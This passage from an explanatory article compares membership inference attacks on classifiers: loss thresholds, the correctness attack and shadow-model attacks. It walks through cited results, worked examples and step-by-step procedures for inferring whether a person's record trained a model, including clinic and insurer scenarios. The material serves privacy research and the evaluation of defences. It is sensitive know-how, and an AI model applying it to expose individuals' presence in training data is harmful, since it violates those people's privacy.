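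The correctness attack thus labels as a member every record that the loss-threshold attack does. It may also label others, because the model may predict a record correctly with a probability below the threshold. The loss-threshold attack can therefore never have a higher recall or a higher false positive rate than the correctness attack. Its advantage is larger than the correctness attack's if the correct but less confident predictions it rejects are more common among non-members than among members.

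Trained two-class models should normally meet the condition, since a model that always gave both labels a probability of 1/2 would have an average loss of exactly ln 2. With many classes, a poorly fitted model's average loss can exceed ln 2. If L_S is 1.2, for example, the threshold is a probability of 0.30. A record whose true label gets 0.35 while a wrong label gets 0.45 then counts as a member, although the model misclassifies it.

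### Ten records on which to compare the attacks

Suppose the kidney clinic's model was trained on only five records, numbered 1 to 5 in the table, and the attacker tests those five and five non-members. All the numbers are invented.

| Record | Member? | Probability of true label | Cross-entropy | Predicted correctly? | Correctness attack | Loss-threshold attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.99 | 0.01 | yes | member | member |
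| 2 | yes | 0.97 | 0.03 | yes | member | member |
| 3 | yes | 0.93 | 0.07 | yes | member | member |
| 4 | yes | 0.88 | 0.13 | yes | member | member |
| 5 | yes | 0.62 | 0.48 | yes | member | non-member |
| 6 | no | 0.95 | 0.05 | yes | member | member |
| 7 | no | 0.74 | 0.30 | yes | member | non-member |
| 8 | no | 0.58 | 0.54 | yes | member | non-member |
| 9 | no | 0.45 | 0.80 | yes | member | non-member |
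| 10 | no | 0.20 | 1.61 | no | non-member | non-member |

The average loss on the five members is 0.14, which corresponds to a probability of 0.87 for the true label. For record 9, the two wrong labels have probabilities of 0.35 and 0.20, so the model still predicts the true label.

The attacks give different results on records 5, 7, 8 and 9. The correctness attack labels all four "member" and the loss-threshold attack labels them "non-member", as the proof requires. The loss-threshold attack is wrong about record 5, a member that the model fits poorly, and right about the other three. Its recall is 4/5 and its false positive rate is 1/5, so its advantage is 0.6. The correctness attack finds all five members but also flags four of the five non-members, so its advantage is 0.2.

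Both attacks are wrong about record 6, a non-member that is easy to classify. With a threshold of L_S, the loss-threshold attack must also miss at least one member, since the members' losses cannot all be below their average.

### Networks of growing size

Yeom and colleagues tested the cross-entropy rule on convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. They used 17,500 MNIST images and 15,000 from each of the two CIFAR collections. They varied overfitting by changing the number of units in each layer, doubling a size setting from 1 to 128. The results fit the Gaussian curve less closely than those for regression and trees, but they found the fit better than one might expect given that the losses are not Gaussian.

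The difference is still large in some cases. On CIFAR-100, the attack's recall was above 0.99 and its precision was 0.874 at one network size, which implies a false positive rate of about 0.14 and an advantage of about 0.85. That advantage is well above 0.68, the most that an attacker who knows only the average training loss could achieve if errors were Gaussian. On MNIST, recall was similar but precision was 0.505, which implies an advantage of only about 0.02.

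Sablayrolles and colleagues compared a single loss threshold with the correctness attack on much larger networks. They trained on half of ImageNet's 1.2 million images and used the rest as non-members. On a ResNet-101 network, the correctness attack was right 76.3% of the time and the loss threshold 90.4%. On VGG-16, another standard design, the figures were 77.4% and 90.8%. They chose the threshold using records whose membership they knew, so an attacker limited to L_S might do worse.

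The loss threshold's lead over the correctness attack also depended on how the networks were trained. Sablayrolles and colleagues trained ResNet-101 on heavily cropped and mirrored versions of the images, which reduces overfitting. The loss threshold then scored 68.0% and the correctness attack 65.4%. For VGG-16, the difference was only half a percentage point.

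## Where does the attacker get the average training loss, and what if it is unknown?

The loss-threshold attack needs only one query per record, but the attacker must also have the record's true label, a way to compute the loss and a threshold. *Towards a Game-theoretic Understanding of Explanation-based Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) points out that a precomputed threshold is useless to an attacker who lacks the true labels and the target model's loss function. The label is always necessary, but an attacker who sets the threshold independently doesn't need the target's loss function. Any measure that falls as the true label's probability rises ranks the records in the same order, so ordinary cross-entropy is enough. If the threshold comes from the developer, as L_S does, the attacker must compute the loss the same way the developer did.

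### Do developers publish it?

Yeom and colleagues write that developers often report the average training loss when they publish an architecture, so that others can compare results. They cite as examples a 2017 code repository for a model of personal photos and two charts in a paper on initialising neural networks.

These two examples are weak support for "often", and both come from people who wanted to show how training went. An attacker needs the loss of the specific model being attacked. If a hospital trains a published architecture on its own patients' data, the resulting model's L_S will differ from the published one. Commercial models today usually come with benchmark scores, which are meant to measure performance on new tasks and do not reveal the training loss. A company that sells predictions has little reason to tell customers how closely its model fits the training data.

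Most later researchers have not relied on a published average training loss. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) assume in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* that a real attacker has only black-box access and some data from the same population as the training data, and must work out any threshold from those.

### What a mean does as a threshold

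Even an attacker who knows L_S exactly may have a poor threshold. L_S depends only on the members' losses, so it carries no information about where the non-members' losses lie. The attack's recall is simply the share of members whose loss is below their own average, and that share depends on the shape of the distribution:

- If the losses are symmetric around the mean, recall is one half.
- If they follow an exponential distribution, the share below a value x is 1 − exp(−x/mean). At the mean this is 1 − 1/e, or 63%.
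- If they are squared Gaussian errors, recall is 68%, as in the regression formulas.

The attack's recall was above 0.99 on Yeom and colleagues' image classifiers, so fewer than 1% of members had a loss of L_S or more. That requires the lopsided distribution described earlier, in which a few large losses pull up the mean. For example, if 990 members have a loss of 0.001 and 10 have a loss of 2, the mean is about 0.021 and recall is 99%. The total distance above a mean always equals the total distance below it, so if 1% of members lie above the mean, they must on average be 99 times as far from it as the other 99% are.

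The ten badly fitted members out of a thousand therefore determine the threshold. If their loss were 0.2 instead of 2, the mean would fall to 0.003, and the attacker would require a probability of 0.997 for the true label instead of 0.979. Recall would still be 99%, but the false positive rate could fall, because a non-member with a probability of 0.99 would count as a member only under the old threshold.

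The high recall has another possible explanation. Yeom and colleagues describe L_S as the average loss "observed during training". If that average was higher than the finished model's average training loss, more members would fall below it, and the high recall would not require such a skewed loss distribution.

### When the average is almost zero

Jayaraman and colleagues tested the original rule on their purchase-history network, which classified every training record correctly. The rule's fixed threshold, evidently the average training loss, was 0.0001. They also looked for the threshold that gave the largest membership advantage. The table compares both thresholds with the correctness attack. Recall and false positive rates follow from the reported advantage and precision, and the last row from the network's accuracy.

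| Attack | Advantage | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss below 0.0001 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Loss below 0.0006 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| Correctness attack | 0.29 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

With the original threshold, the attack missed more than a third of the members and did only slightly better than the correctness attack. Its recall was close to the 63% expected if losses were exponentially distributed, so not all networks have losses as extremely skewed as those in Yeom and colleagues' networks. A threshold six times higher found nearly all members but raised a few more false alarms.

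The two loss thresholds correspond to probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.9994, so rounding matters. If a developer's log shows four decimals, an average loss of 0.00004 appears as 0.0000, and no record can have a loss below zero. Rounding can also help the attacker. If the service rounds probabilities to three decimals, every probability above 0.9995 becomes 1 and the loss becomes 0. The threshold of 0.0001 then works like one of 0.0005, which is close to the best threshold.

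### When the reported loss measures something else

A developer's training log often contains a number called "loss" that differs from the finished model's average cross-entropy on its training records. There are several common reasons:

- **Regularisation.** Many developers add a penalty for large parameters to the loss during training. The penalty says nothing about any single record, but the log may include it.
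- **Data augmentation.** If the developer trains on cropped or mirrored copies of the images, the log shows the loss on those copies. They are usually harder to classify than the originals that the attacker submits.
- **Averaging over an epoch.** An epoch is one pass through the training data. Training software often averages the loss over the whole pass while the model is still improving. If the loss falls steadily from 0.30 to 0.10 during the pass, the log shows 0.20, although the model finishes at about 0.10.
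- **A different loss function.** With label smoothing, the developer trains the model to give the true label a probability of, say, 0.9 and to share the rest among the other labels. If there are ten labels and the model does this perfectly, its smoothed loss is 0.545, but its ordinary cross-entropy is only 0.105.

All four usually make the reported figure too high. A higher threshold can only add to the records the attacker flags as members, so neither recall nor the false positive rate can fall. The attack can get better or worse, depending on which records are added. In the ten-record example from the kidney clinic, L_S was 0.14 and the advantage was 0.6. If the logged loss included a penalty of 0.20, the threshold would rise to 0.34. The attacker would then also flag record 7, a non-member with a loss of 0.30, and the advantage would drop to 0.4. But for Jayaraman and colleagues' network,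 a reported loss several times too high would have improved the attack.

### Regression with only one published error

For regression models, the published figure is more likely to be a standard error, the typical size of the model's errors. Yeom and colleagues observe that developers often publish just one such value. If it is the spread of errors on training records, σ_S, the attacker can use it as the threshold. In the dose example, this lowered the advantage only from 0.32 to 0.30, and on real data it sometimes worked better than a threshold based on both spreads.

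The single published value might instead be the error on new data, σ_D, which developers have more reason to advertise. An attacker who mistook it for σ_S would set the threshold too high. Under the Gaussian assumption, if σ_D is twice σ_S, recall would be 95% and the false positive rate 68%, giving an advantage of 0.27. The mistake matters more for a badly overfitted model. If σ_D is ten times σ_S, the advantage would be 0.32, compared with 0.60 using the correct σ_S and 0.80 for an attacker who knew both values.

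### Estimating the threshold from known records

An attacker who already knows some members can average the target model's loss on them. Németh, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy and Accuracy Implications of Model Complexity and Integration*, did this in federated learning, where several participants train a shared model without pooling their data. They attacked individual participants' models, assuming the attacker knew roughly 1% of each participant's training records. They excluded participants for whom the attacker knew fewer than four members, because those results varied too much between runs.

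A skewed distribution makes the problem worse. In the example with 990 well-fitted and 10 badly fitted members, suppose the attacker knows ten members chosen at random. About 90% of the time, all ten are well fitted and the estimated mean is 0.001, far below the true value of 0.021. If one of the ten is badly fitted, the estimate jumps to 0.2, almost ten times the true value. Even with 100 known members, the attacker would miss all the badly fitted ones about a third of the time. The attacker could instead use a percentile, such as the loss that 90% of the known members fall below, which would be steadier than the mean.

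Known non-members are usually easier to find, since any record created after training will do. Chen and colleagues list several attacks that use such reference data without shadow models. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* sets the threshold at a percentile of non-members' losses, which lets the attacker choose the false positive rate in advance.

### Setting the threshold on a shadow model

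If the attacker knows no members, the usual substitute is a model of the attacker's own. Yeom and colleagues already suggested this for regression: an attacker who knows the training algorithm can draw new training sets, train models on them and measure both spreads. For classifiers, the procedure is as follows:

1. Collect records from the same population as the target's training data, and divide them into two sets.
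2. Train a shadow model on one set, copying the target's design and training as closely as possible.
3. Compute the shadow model's loss on every record in both sets.
4. Try different thresholds and keep the one that best separates the shadow model's members from its non-members.
5. Use that threshold on the target model.

In step 4, Song and Mittal choose the threshold with the highest accuracy. Jayaraman and colleagues instead set a limit on false alarms and maximise recall within it. They found the threshold of 0.0006 by varying that limit.

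Step 4 is possible because the attacker knows the shadow model's members. Some researchers search for the best threshold on the target model itself, which takes knowledge that a real attacker lacks. For example, *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training* (2020) tries every possible threshold on the target's own training and test records and reports the highest accuracy. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* also defines the loss attack with an adjustable threshold instead of L_S. The attacker may therefore know much more in one paper than in another, even when both credit the attack to Yeom and colleagues.

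Chen and colleagues measured how much this help improves an attack that compares the true label's probability with a separate threshold for each class. They chose the thresholds once from the target's true membership records and once from five shadow models. The table shows the attack's accuracy in percent on tests with equal numbers of members and non-members. The last column, calculated from these figures, shows the share of the improvement over random guessing that remained with shadow models.

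| Data set and model | Thresholds from true membership | Thresholds from shadow models | Share of improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 81.9 | 80.3 | 95% |
| CIFAR-100, Swin-T | 67.8 | 64.8 | 83% |
| CIFAR-100, four-layer network | 65.1 | 60.9 | 72% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 66.2 | 60.7 | 66% |
| ImageNet100, WideResNet-28 | 62.9 | 56.0 | 46% |

The shadow thresholds worked almost as well on the most vulnerable model but lost more than half of the improvement on ImageNet100, a set of images in 100 classes. Chen and colleagues attribute such drops to differences between the target's training data and the attacker's. The comparison probably exaggerates the drops somewhat, because the thresholds based on true membership were fitted to the same records used to score the attack and so also benefit from chance patterns in those records.

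The shadow model's data may not have to match the target's closely if the target leaks a lot. In *MEMBERSHIP-DOCTOR*, He, Li and colleagues (2022) attacked a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. Attack accuracy was 98.2% with shadow data from the same collection and 98.3% with images gathered from the internet. With members and non-members so far apart, a slightly misplaced threshold would do little harm. This result is weaker evidence about targets such as the ImageNet100 model, where the two groups overlap much more.

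### One threshold per class

A model may fit some classes much better than others, especially if it was trained on far more examples of them. Suppose the kidney clinic has many patients with normal kidneys and few whose kidneys are failing. Typical losses might be 0.05 for members and 0.15 for non-members in the normal group, and 0.30 and 0.90 in the failing group. With a single threshold of 0.20, the attacker would call both typical "normal" records members and both typical "failing" records non-members. The attacker would get all four right by using a threshold of 0.10 for the normal group and 0.60 for the failing group.

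Song and Mittal used a shadow model to choose a separate threshold for each class. On an undefended Texas hospital model, this raised attack accuracy from 64.7% with a single threshold to 67.8%. The correctness attack reached 64.4% on the same model, so almost all of the benefit of seeing probabilities came from using separate thresholds. On a version trained with early stopping, separate thresholds raised accuracy from 55.8% to 59.4%.

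Class-based thresholds do not always help. When Jayaraman and colleagues used them on their purchase-history network, the largest advantage was 0.616, compared with 0.619 for a single threshold. Each class also needs enough shadow records to set a reliable threshold, which is difficult when some classes are rare. Some attacks set a separate threshold for each record. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) explains that this is because one global threshold misclassifies easy non-members as members.

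### Does the attack need a shadow model?

Surveys disagree about whether metric-based attacks, which compare a number computed from the model's output with a threshold, need a shadow model. He and colleagues write that the attacker has to train one for these attacks too. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Attacks*, write that these attacks don't need one because they use a "pre-defined" threshold.

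Wu and colleagues are right if the attacker has a published L_S or can calculate a threshold from known members or non-members. Otherwise, someone still has to define the "pre-defined" threshold, usually by training a shadow model. The statement by He and colleagues is too broad, because their own list of metric-based attacks includes the correctness attack, which has no threshold.

Yeom and colleagues presented their attack as needing only the average training loss, L_S, whereas Shokri and colleagues' attacker needed suitable data and knowledge of the type of model. An attacker who has to set the threshold on a shadow model needs that data and knowledge too. The loss-threshold attack still requires less training, because one shadow model can be enough and the attacker does not have to train a second classifier to interpret model outputs.

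## How close does it come to attacks that train many shadow models?

The loss-threshold attack uses one number per record, which depends only on the probability the model gives to the true label. Shokri and colleagues instead feed all the probabilities the model returns into another classifier, which decides whether the record is a member. To train this classifier, the attacker needs outputs from models whose members are known, which is why the attack uses shadow models.

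### How the shadow-model attack works

Suppose the target sorts shoppers into 100 types, and its developer trained it on the purchase histories of 10,000 customers. The attacker then proceeds as follows:

1. Collect the histories of other shoppers from the same population.
2. Draw 10,000 of these histories as a training set and another 10,000 as a test set, and train a shadow model on the training set. If the developer used a commercial prediction service, use the same service. The attacker then doesn't need to know what type of model the service builds.
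3. Submit both sets to the shadow model and record the 100 probabilities it returns for each history. Label the outputs "in" for the training set and "out" for the test set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each further shadow model. The sets for different shadow models may overlap.
5. Sort all the labelled outputs by the shopper's true type, and train a separate attack classifier for each type. Each classifier takes the 100 probabilities and predicts "in" or "out".
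6. To test a record, query the target once and pass its output to the attack classifier for the record's true type.

Shokri and colleagues train one attack classifier per class because a model's typical probabilities differ from class to class. For the same reason, later researchers set a separate loss threshold for each class.

Testing a record takes one query, as in the loss-threshold attack. Most of the computation goes into preparation, because the attacker has to train every shadow model in much the same way as the developer trained the target. Shokri and colleagues trained 100 shadow models for the CIFAR collections, 60 for the location data, 50 for MNIST, 20 each for the purchase and Adult data, and 10 for the Texas hospital data. They expected more shadow models to make the attack more accurate, since each one provides more training examples for the attack classifiers.

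Training one attack classifier per class takes many examples because they are divided among the classes. With 10,000 histories and 100 types of shopper, each shadow model's training set contains an average of 100 histories of each type. A single shadow model would therefore give each attack classifier about 100 "in" examples and 100 "out" examples, which is very few for a classifier with 100 inputs. Twenty shadow models give it about 2,000 of each.

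The attacker also needs data for the shadow models. Shokri and colleagues tried three sources when they attacked Google's purchase model with 100 classes:

| Shadow data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Real histories of other shoppers | 0.935 | 0.994 |
| Invented histories, each product drawn separately at its known frequency | 0.795 | 0.991 |
| Invented histories, found by querying the target | 0.896 | 0.526 |

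To invent a history by querying the target, the attacker starts with a random one, changes some of the products and keeps the change if the target's probability for a chosen class does not fall. The search ends when that probability is high enough. It took an average of 156 queries per history, so the 30,000 histories in this experiment needed about 4.7 million. The method also worked badly for rare classes, and the attack's precision was below 0.1 for a few of them.

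Training the shadow models on noisy real data reduced the attack's precision less. On the location data, precision was 0.678 with clean shadow data, 0.666 when random values replaced 10% of the features, and 0.613 when they replaced 20%.

### The original comparison

Yeom and colleagues compared their loss-threshold attack with the shadow-model attack on three image collections. Both attacks had a recall above 0.99. The table gives the reported precision and the false positive rates it implies if recall is taken as 1.

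| Data set | Precision, loss threshold | Precision, shadow models | False positive rate, loss threshold | False positive rate, shadow models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.505 | 0.517 | 98% | 93% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.694 | 0.72–0.74 | 44% | 35–39% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.874 | above 0.99 | 14% | at most 1% |

Yeom and colleagues concluded that their attack had "slightly lower precision" than the one by Shokri and colleagues but needed far less computation and background knowledge. Their attack makes a single query, while they said the other required training "hundreds of shadow models". That was an exaggeration, since Shokri and colleagues never used more than 100 for any one data set. The journal version, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2020), *Overfitting, robustness, and malicious algorithms*, changed "hundreds" to "dozens".

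"Slightly lower" is a fair description of the CIFAR-10 result. On MNIST the description hardly matters, because both attacks wrongly flag more than nine in ten non-members as members. On CIFAR-100 it is misleading. The loss-threshold attack's precision was about 12 percentage points lower there, and it raised at least fourteen times as many false alarms. If only 10% of the tested records were members, its precision would drop to 44%, while that of the shadow-model attack would still be at least 92%.

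The comparison is also weakened because the two attacks had different targets. Yeom and colleagues trained their own networks, with four convolutional layers, and took the shadow-model figures from the earlier paper, whose CIFAR networks had two. They matched the width of the networks, and the training sets were similar in size. Their CIFAR networks were trained on 7,500 images. On CIFAR-10, Shokri and colleagues had reported a precision of 0.74 with 5,000 training images and 0.72 with 10,000, which is evidently where the range in the table comes from. But those figures are medians over the classes, while the loss-threshold figures are for all records together.

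The mismatch is worst for MNIST, where Shokri and colleagues attacked a model built by Google's service without knowing its type. Given that model's training and test accuracy, even the correctness attack would have had a precision of 0.515 on it, higher than the 0.505 that the loss-threshold attack achieved on the other network. Nearly all of the difference on MNIST could therefore come from the models rather than the attacks.

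The same check gives a different result for CIFAR-100. The largest model that Shokri and colleagues trained on these images classified only 20% of new images correctly, so the correctness attack's precision could have been at most 0.83. The shadow-model attack reached 0.97. Its classifiers clearly used information in the probabilities that the correctness attack ignores, but a well-chosen loss threshold might have captured the same information. Finding out would require running both attacks on the same model, which neither paper did.

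### One shadow model instead of many

In *ML-Leaks*, Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2019) asked how much of the preparation was necessary. They trained one shadow model and a single attack classifier for all classes. The classifier's only inputs were the model's three highest probabilities, in descending order, or both probabilities if there were only two classes.

On a CIFAR-100 network, this attack had a precision and a recall of 0.95, compared with 0.95 and 0.94 for the version with 10 shadow models and 100 attack classifiers. On four other data sets, Salem and colleagues increased the number of shadow models in their own attack from 1 to 10 and saw no significant difference. The original attack used up to 100 shadow models, so these tests do not cover its full scale.

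Pooling the classes probably explains why one shadow model was enough. The single classifier has only three inputs and learns from thousands of examples across all classes, so it needs much less data than 100 separate classifiers with 100 inputs each.

The CIFAR-100 target was extremely overfitted, with a gap of 78 percentage points between training and test accuracy. The correctness attack would have found every member of its training data, but also mislabelled 22% of non-members as members. Training a single shadow model reduced that error to 5%, though the attack then missed 5% of the members.

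Salem and colleagues then made the shadow model less and less like the target. On purchase data with 100 classes, the attack's precision was 0.89 when the two had the same design. Halving the shadow model's hidden units, batch size and regularisation lowered precision to 0.86, and doubling them lowered it to 0.82. An attacker who did not know whether the target was a neural network, a logistic regression or a random forest could train one shadow model of each type and pool their outputs. This worked about as well as knowing the type when the target was a neural network or a logistic regression, but precision fell from 1.0 to 0.94 when it was a random forest.

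The attack could work even when the shadow and target models were trained on different kinds of data. An attack classifier trained on the outputs of a model for newsgroup posts identified members of the CIFAR-100 image model with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.93. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the three highest probabilities, which formed similar clusters for members in both models, and similar clusters for non-members. The method failed for pairs of data sets without such clusters, such as MNIST and the purchase data with 10 classes. In *MEMBERSHIP-DOCTOR*, He and colleagues likewise found that shadow data gathered from the internet worked as well as data from the target's own collection.

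A classifier that works equally well on newsgroup posts and photographs can't depend on anything specific to either. It has most likely learned a general rule, for example that one very high probability indicates a member. An attacker could apply that rule directly with a threshold.

Salem and colleagues' simplest attack trains no shadow model. It calls a record a member if the model's highest probability exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they submitted 1,000 random inputs, such as images of pure noise, as stand-ins for non-members and chose a value that only the top 10% exceeded. On most data sets the attack did only slightly worse than one with a shadow model, mainly in precision, but it did badly on some, such as the purchase data with 10 classes. No fixed threshold, such as a probability of 0.5, worked well on all the data sets.

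Like any attack that uses only the highest probability, this one does not need a record's true label, but it mistakes non-members for members when the model misclassifies them with high confidence.

### Both attacks on the same target

In *Quantifying Membership Inference Vulnerability via Generalization Gap and Other Model Metrics* (2020), Bentley, Gibney and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and rebuilt Shokri and colleagues' attack with 10 shadow models. They compared it with the correctness attack and with an attack that divides the probability of the true label into equal intervals. For each interval, the attacker uses shadow models to estimate whether an example is more likely to be a member or a non-member.

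| Attack | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness attack | 0.746 | 0.663 | 1.000 |
| Intervals of the true label's probability | 0.777 | 0.725 | 0.988 |
| Shadow models with attack classifiers | 0.793 | 0.715 | 0.973 |

The correctness attack achieved 84% of the shadow-model attack's improvement over guessing. The interval attack came closer still, with a reported accuracy of 0.777. However, its reported precision of 0.725 and recall of 0.988 imply an accuracy of about 0.81 on a test set split evenly between members and non-members, which would put it ahead of the shadow-model attack.

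Bentley and colleagues suspect that the attack classifiers mainly learn the target's generalisation gap. Their evidence is that the shadow models' training and test accuracies were close to the target's. The explanation fits this network, but it can't be true in general, because on Google's purchase model with 100 classes the shadow-model attack was far more precise than the correctness attack could have been.

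They also prove that the correctness attack is the most accurate one possible when half the tested records are members and the attacker knows only whether the prediction is correct and how accurate the model is on members and on non-members. The best strategy can change when the share of members is different. If 10% of the tested records are members, this attacker should call every record a non-member unless the model's training accuracy is at least nine times its test accuracy.

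Jayaraman and colleagues ran the loss-threshold and shadow-model attacks on their purchase-history network. In their original forms, the shadow-model attack was clearly better, with an advantage of 0.51 against 0.34. But the loss-threshold attack used the average training loss as its threshold, which was a poor choice for this network. The better threshold described earlier raised its advantage to 0.62. This shows that the loss-threshold attack did worse at first because of its threshold, and that the loss carried enough information to close the gap. It does not prove that the loss is the better signal, since only the loss-threshold attack was tuned.

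They also tuned both attacks for the highest possible precision. For the shadow-model attack, this meant raising the confidence its classifier needs to answer "member" from 0.5 to about 0.78. On this network, tuning did not improve either attack's precision much. Precision peaked at 73.0% for the loss threshold and 73.4% for the shadow-model attack, a difference smaller than the shadow-model attack's variation between runs. At those settings, the loss threshold found about 96% of members and the shadow-model attack only about 6%.

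Song and Mittal made the broadest of the older comparisons. The table shows attack accuracy, in percent, on five undefended models. The confidence threshold is a loss threshold expressed as a probability. Song and Mittal set a separate one for each class, using a shadow model. The neural-network results come from earlier papers on the same kinds of model.

| Target model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Neural-network attack | Confidence threshold |
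|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase, 100 classes | 99.8 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 67.1 |
| Texas | 81.0 | 52.3 | 63.0 | 67.8 |
| Texas, more overfitted | 99.95 | 51.8 | 74.0 | 79.0 |
| Location | 100 | 60.7 | 81.1 | 76.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 83.0 | 67.7 | 73.7 |

With a separate threshold for each class, the threshold attack was about five or six percentage points more accurate than the neural-network attack on both Texas models and on CIFAR-100. It was half a point less accurate on the purchase data and about five points less accurate on the location data. Even a single threshold for all classes beat the neural-network attack on the less overfitted Texas model, with 64.7% accuracy compared to 63.0%.

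For the overfitted Texas model and the location model, Song and Mittal took the best of six attack classifiers from the earlier paper, so the neural-network attacks in this table were not weak versions. In another comparison, they included an attack that has access to the target's parameters and uses the gradient of the loss, which indicates how training on the record would change them. It scored 68.3% on the less overfitted Texas model and 74.3% on CIFAR-100, less than one point above the thresholds. Access to the parameters helped substantially only on the purchase data, where the attack scored 73.4%.

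### What the other probabilities add

An attack classifier uses all the probabilities a model outputs, while a loss threshold uses only the true label's probability. Shokri and colleagues tested ways of limiting a model's output, and their results show how much the other probabilities help the attack. The table gives the attack's accuracy against two networks with 100 classes each.

| What the model returns | Purchase | Texas |
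|---|---|---|
| All 100 probabilities | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| The three highest, with their labels | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| The highest, with its label | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Only the predicted label | 0.66 | 0.73 |

Hiding 97 of the 100 probabilities made no measurable difference to the attack. With only the highest probability, the attack kept 93% of its improvement over guessing on the purchase data and 97% on the Texas data. For a correctly classified record, the highest probability belongs to the true label, so it is the number a loss threshold uses. This explains why thresholds can compete with classifiers that use the whole output.

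With two classes, the full output can't help at all, because each probability is 1 minus the other. With more classes, the attacker can also look at how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong labels. Song and Mittal combined all the probabilities into one number, the modified prediction entropy:

modified entropy = −(1 − p) ln p − Σ q ln(1 − q)

Here p is the probability of the true label, and the sum runs over the probabilities q of all the other labels. The result is 0 if the model is certain of the true label, and it grows without limit as the model becomes certain of a wrong one. Ordinary entropy measures only how spread out the probabilities are, so it is 0 in both cases.

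Suppose a model gives the true label a probability of 0.50 on each of two records, so both have a cross-entropy of 0.69. On the first record, it gives the other 0.50 to a single wrong label, and the modified entropy is 0.69. On the second, it gives 0.01 to each of 50 wrong labels, and the modified entropy is 0.35. A threshold on the modified entropy can distinguish these records, although a loss threshold can't.

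The distinction mattered only for the model trained on location data, where it raised attack accuracy from 76.3% to 78.1% and closed more than a third of the gap to the neural-network attack. On the other four models, it changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points. The location model is therefore the best evidence in this comparison that a trained classifier can use patterns in the full output that a threshold on the loss misses.

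Probabilities can also show differences between models that accuracy does not show. Shokri and colleagues trained models on the same purchase data using Google's service and two settings of Amazon's. The comparison below gives the correctness attack's precision, calculated from the models' accuracies, and the shadow-model attack's median precision over the classes.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Correctness attack | Shadow-model attack |
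|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, default setting | 0.941 | 0.468 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Amazon, more training passes | 1.000 | 0.504 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Google | 0.999 | 0.656 | 0.60 | 0.94 |

Of the three models, Google's was the most accurate on new records and had the smallest accuracy gap, so the correctness attack would work least well on it. But it leaked the most to an attacker who could see the probabilities.

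It is less clear why having more classes helps the attacker. Shokri and colleagues suggested that it gives the attacker more numbers to look at. Chen and colleagues offer a similar explanation for an experiment in which they trained one model on CIFAR-100's detailed labels and another on its broader categories. With the broader categories, the accuracy of an attack classifier fell from 63.0% to 59.1%, and the accuracy of a threshold on the true label's probability fell from 81.9% to 74.6%. The threshold attack uses one number however many the model returns, so the number of outputs can't be the whole explanation. The detailed labels probably also force the model to fit its training images more closely.

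### Why a trained classifier can lose to a threshold

A classifier that receives the true label and all the probabilities has enough information to reproduce a loss threshold, so in principle it should never do worse than one. It can still do worse if the attacker trains it poorly.

Song and Mittal blame poorly chosen settings in the attack classifier, such as the number of hidden layers or the learning rate, which a threshold doesn't have. The classifier also has to learn from examples that the true label's probability is the most informative input, and when each of 100 classes has its own classifier, each may have few examples.

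The simplified attack of Salem and colleagues avoids the shortage of examples but discards the true label. Its classifier receives only three sorted probabilities, so it too tends to label records as members when the target model misclassifies them with high confidence.

The 2026 evaluation by Chen and colleagues shows how large the difference can be on more recent networks. The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of the two kinds of attack classifier with that of thresholds on the true label's probability, set separately for each class using five shadow models. The classifiers' figures come from tests designed to show each attack at its best, so the comparison does not favour the thresholds.

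| Data set and model | Confidence threshold | One attack classifier per class | One classifier, three highest probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.3 | 63.0 | 73.6 |
| CIFAR-100, Swin-T | 64.8 | 55.2 | 56.3 |
| CIFAR-100, four-layer network | 60.9 | 51.2 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 60.7 | 54.1 | 52.9 |
| ImageNet100, WideResNet-28 | 56.0 | 50.3 | 50.0 |

The thresholds did better on all five models. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, they beat the original kind of shadow-model attack by 17 points. In two cases the simplified classifier scored exactly 50%, the score a classifier would get by giving the same answer for every record.

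Trained classifiers could score higher than they did here. One classifier had the true label and the model's full output but scored 63%, while comparing just one of its inputs with a threshold was enough for 80% on the same model. Five shadow models may also have been too few for an attack that originally used 100 on CIFAR, although Salem and colleagues found no benefit from extra shadow models in their version. Someone who runs only a trained attack can therefore badly underestimate how much a model leaks.

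How the threshold is set also matters. Chen and colleagues tested an attack that sets its threshold without a shadow model. On CIFAR-100 it scored 75.1% against ResNet-18, 63.9% against the deeper ResNet-34 and 76.9% against the still deeper ResNet-50. When they instead chose a threshold for each class using knowledge of the true members, the scores varied much less, from 81.9% to 83.8%. The three networks leaked about equally to that second attack, so a misplaced threshold probably caused the first attack's lower score on ResNet-34.

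The threshold attacks that beat neural-network attacks, from Song and Mittal in 2020 and Chen and colleagues in 2026, used the same signal as the attack Yeom and colleagues proposed, but set their thresholds with shadow models rather than the average training loss. The original attack has a weaker record. It raised far more false alarms than the shadow-model attack on CIFAR-100, though on a different network, and had a smaller advantage on the purchase-history network of Jayaraman and colleagues.

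Newer attacks instead use shadow models to estimate what loss each record would have if the target had not trained on it. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, Chen and colleagues measured an accuracy of at most 75.3% for two such attacks, also below the thresholds' 80.3%. However, these attacks were designed less for average accuracy than for finding some members with very few false alarms.

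## Can the attack say with confidence that one particular record was used?

Most of the tests described so far used equal numbers of members and non-members, but an attacker who asks about one particular person rarely starts from even odds. If the insurer in the HIV example screens thousands of applicants, perhaps one in a hundred was a patient of the clinic.

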